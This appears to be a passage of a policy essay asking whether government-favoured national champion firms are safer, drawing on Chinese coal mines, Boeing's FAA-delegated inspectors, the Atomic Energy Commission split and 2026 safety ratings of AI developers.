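*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities in the United States that are subject to the same environmental laws. The sample includes more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals, with records from 2000 to 2011, and more than 4,200 water utilities, with records from 2010 to 2013 (Marginal Revolution, *Governments are more likely than businesses to break pollution regulations*, 2015).

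Public power plants and hospitals were 9 percent more likely than private ones to be violating the Clean Air Act, and 20 percent more likely to have committed a high-priority violation. Public water utilities had 14 percent more health violations, according to a summary on an LSE blog. Regulators were also 20 percent less likely to fine public plants and hospitals for violating the Act. The other differences in punishment were tiny, at 1 percent for punitive sanctions under the Clean Air Act and 3 percent for formal action against water utilities. The evidence that public facilities break the rules more often is therefore stronger than the evidence that regulators punish them less.

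Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to politics. A town that has to modernise its waterworks may have to raise bills before an election, and its mayor can complain to other politicians if the regulator is strict. The regulator also suffers politically when it punishes another part of government.

The pattern does not hold everywhere. In *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, Earnhart and Jacobson found that non-municipal government-owned treatment plants exceeded legal pollution limits less often than private plants. In most of their results, government-owned plants also responded more strongly to enforcement. Public ownership is only a rough stand-in for official favour, though, since most of China's AI champions had no state equity.

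### Why large state coal mines had fewer deaths

The best evidence that favoured firms can be safer comes from Chinese coal mining. According to official figures from the mid-2000s, large state mines had about one death per million tonnes of coal, while small township mines, run by local communities or private owners, had about five. The state mines had the closest ties to the government, so such ties alone cannot determine how safe a company is.

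Scale and investment probably explain most of this. The owner of a large mine can pay for engineers, gas sensors, strong ventilation and machines that keep people away from the coal face. The owner also expects to operate the mine for decades, so equipment that takes ten years to pay for itself is worth buying. The owner of a small mine with an uncertain licence may prefer to dig quickly and spend nothing on safety.

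Counting deaths per tonne also favours mechanised mines, because they need fewer miners to produce each tonne. Suppose a miner produces 1,000 tonnes a year in a large mine and 250 in a township mine. Producing a million tonnes in a year then takes 1,000 miners in the large mine and 4,000 in the township mine. If one miner dies in the large mine and five die in the township mine, the death rates are 1 and 1.25 per 1,000 miners. On these assumed figures, the large mine has 80% fewer deaths per tonne but only 20% fewer per miner.

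China later closed thousands of small mines. Coal mining deaths fell from nearly 7,000 in 2002 to a few hundred a year by the late 2010s, though stricter inspection and new machinery also contributed. This large gain from concentrating an industry in fewer, stronger companies is probably the best argument for national champions.

### Boeing's employees as inspectors

A large company may know more about its products than its regulator does, so the regulator may rely on the company's own staff for checks. Boeing is the only American maker of large passenger jets. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, lets selected Boeing employees check designs on its behalf while Boeing pays their salaries.

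Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not know this.

A House of Representatives committee investigated and found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated wrongly, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. At least four of the employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about this result, but none reported it to the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

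Congress changed the arrangement in December 2020 but did not abolish it. The FAA now approves each of these employees itself and gives them an adviser at the agency. Managers who interfere with their work risk civil penalties. Boeing must disclose more about systems that could cause a crash, and the FAA has to examine new safety-critical features before it delegates work on them.

These changes gave the employees a second place to report problems, but Boeing still employs them. In February 2024 a group of experts that Congress had asked for found that managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs. A month earlier, a panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out its bolts, which was a manufacturing fault and not a failure of design approval. The FAA responded by limiting 737 MAX production to 38 a month, a useful example of how to penalise a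 company that a country can't replace.

Flying became extremely safe during decades in which the FAA delegated a lot of work, so Boeing's case doesn't prove that delegation is dangerous in general. Pressure to compete with Airbus also probably mattered more at Boeing than official favour did. But on the 737 MAX, the FAA depended on Boeing for facts that the company had a commercial reason not to volunteer.

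### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of its researchers testified that they doubted emergency cooling systems would work as predicted. When Congress split the agency in 1974, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over reactor safety, while research, promotion and weapons went to a body that later became part of the Department of Energy.

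The split changed whom the safety staff worked for, but many of the same people kept working under the same rules. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived. Supervision became stronger after the accident, with permanent inspectors at every plant.

Even this did not remove the pressure to protect a plant owner's income. In late 2001 the regulator's staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down and check for cracks, but the regulator let it run for several weeks longer. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's lid. The regulator's inspector general concluded that the owner's costs had influenced the decision to wait.

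The weapons plants are a rough comparison, because the Department of Energy continued to both run and regulate them. Several became badly contaminated, and in 1989 the FBI raided one, Rocky Flats in Colorado. The plants were also older than most power reactors and operated in secret, so the lack of an outside regulator was only one of their problems.

China tried a similar split in 2001, when it took oversight of workplace safety away from the ministries responsible for production. But enforcement stayed with local boards, under officials whose careers depended on economic growth. In Fisman and Wang's data, the safety gap between connected and unconnected companies closed only in provinces that also changed the promotion criteria for those officials.

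### Ratings of AI developers

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fullest comparison of AI developers. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from benchmark results to whistleblower policies. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 out of 4.3. Three of the nine companies are Chinese, and of these only Alibaba's cloud division has one of the national titles from 2017.

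| | Alibaba Cloud | Z.ai | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| National title | Smart cities | None | None |
| Overall score | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- |
| Governance and accountability | D- | F | F |
| Published safety framework | No | No | No |
| Answered the institute's survey | No | Yes | No |

Alibaba and Z.ai have practically the same score, and one company with a national champion title is too few for a comparison. Baidu and Tencent, which also have titles, are not in the index. Alibaba's title was also for managing cities, while the experts mostly judged its general AI models. The institute attributes the three companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation and not to their own safety leadership, and that regulation applies to companies with or without a title.

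Government favour does not match the safety ratings outside China either. Anthropic came first a few months after the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. Mistral, partly owned by a French state bank, came last with 0.33. A lack of money could explain Mistral's score, since it is much smaller than the leaders, but Elon Musk's xAI had plenty of money and scored only 0.65.

The grades depend mainly on what companies publish, so a company that tests thoroughly in private can get the same F as one that doesn't test at all. Chinese developers publish very little. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The developers had published safety results for only 31 of these models, and for only nine of those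 by launch.

Tests of the models themselves avoid some of this problem. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, compares models from 15 developers around the world. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that in the first round, only Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models scored above 80 on every safeguard test. By early 2026, safeguards against misuse had improved but safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

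In November 2026 DeepSeek paid for an outside evaluation of one of its newest models. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) says that the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results, and that DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. These are good terms. The Future of Life Institute had criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind because developer payments limited the independence of their outside testing. China's national titles never required such an outside test.

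A newer index, in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It can compare champions with other developers on the same questions, but only on refusals. A model that scores well may still be unsafe in other ways, such as giving bad advice about a rash.

### States pick firms that are already strong

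Better ratings would still not isolate the effect of being named a champion, because governments usually choose firms that are already large and capable. Champions might turn out safer because they could already afford more safety staff when they were chosen, or have more accidents because they had more customers.

In Fisman and Wang's data, connected companies had about seven times as many deaths as unconnected ones before any adjustment. When they compared the same company with and without a connection, the connected figure was only about twice as high. Most of the original gap therefore came from other differences between the companies, not from the connection.

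Researchers can't do the same for China's first AI champions, because nobody was rating their safety before 2017. They could instead compare the winners with companies that narrowly missed a title, since the two groups should be fairly similar. The science ministry would first have to publish how its expert panels ranked the applicants.

South Korea's competition for state-supplied processors offers a better opportunity to study this question, because the government drops the weaker teams after each review. Safety tests of every team's model at each review, including those of teams that had lost support, would show whether public backing affects safety. With only five teams, though, researchers could detect only a very large effect.

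### What carries over to AI

Boeing's case applies most directly to AI. AI regulators also rely on developers for access and expertise, and AI engineers whose salaries depend on a launch face the same pressure as aircraft engineers. The 2020 aircraft certification reforms could be applied to AI almost unchanged, especially the duty to disclose changes to a critical system while the regulator is still reviewing it.

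Fisman and Wang's finding about inspections is a good reason to check for the same problem in AI. The pattern they found, leniency before an accident and strictness afterwards, fits what happened to Baidu in Wuhan, where smaller stoppages in 2024 led to no known safety penalty, but this is evidence from only one city. Governments could publish how often they inspect each robotaxi company or test each developer's models. The public could then see, before an accident, whether a champion gets fewer inspections than rivals of a similar size.

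The death rates themselves cannot be applied to AI companies. A mining company's victims are mostly its own workers, and everyone can agree that they died at work, but AI accidents are much harder to define and count.

The lesson from the large coal mines applies only partly to AI. Rich developers can afford more testing, but methods for controlling advanced AI are still imperfect, whereas mining engineers already knew that ventilation prevents gas explosions. And unlike an explosion, which is confined to one mine, a fault in a champion's model can affect every hospital or car that uses it on the same day.

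Tying officials' promotions to safety would require a harm that can be counted. A city could try this with robotaxis by counting collisions and stoppages per million kilometres. There is no agreed way to count harms from chatbots, and an official judged on the number of reported incidents would have good reason to discourage reporting.
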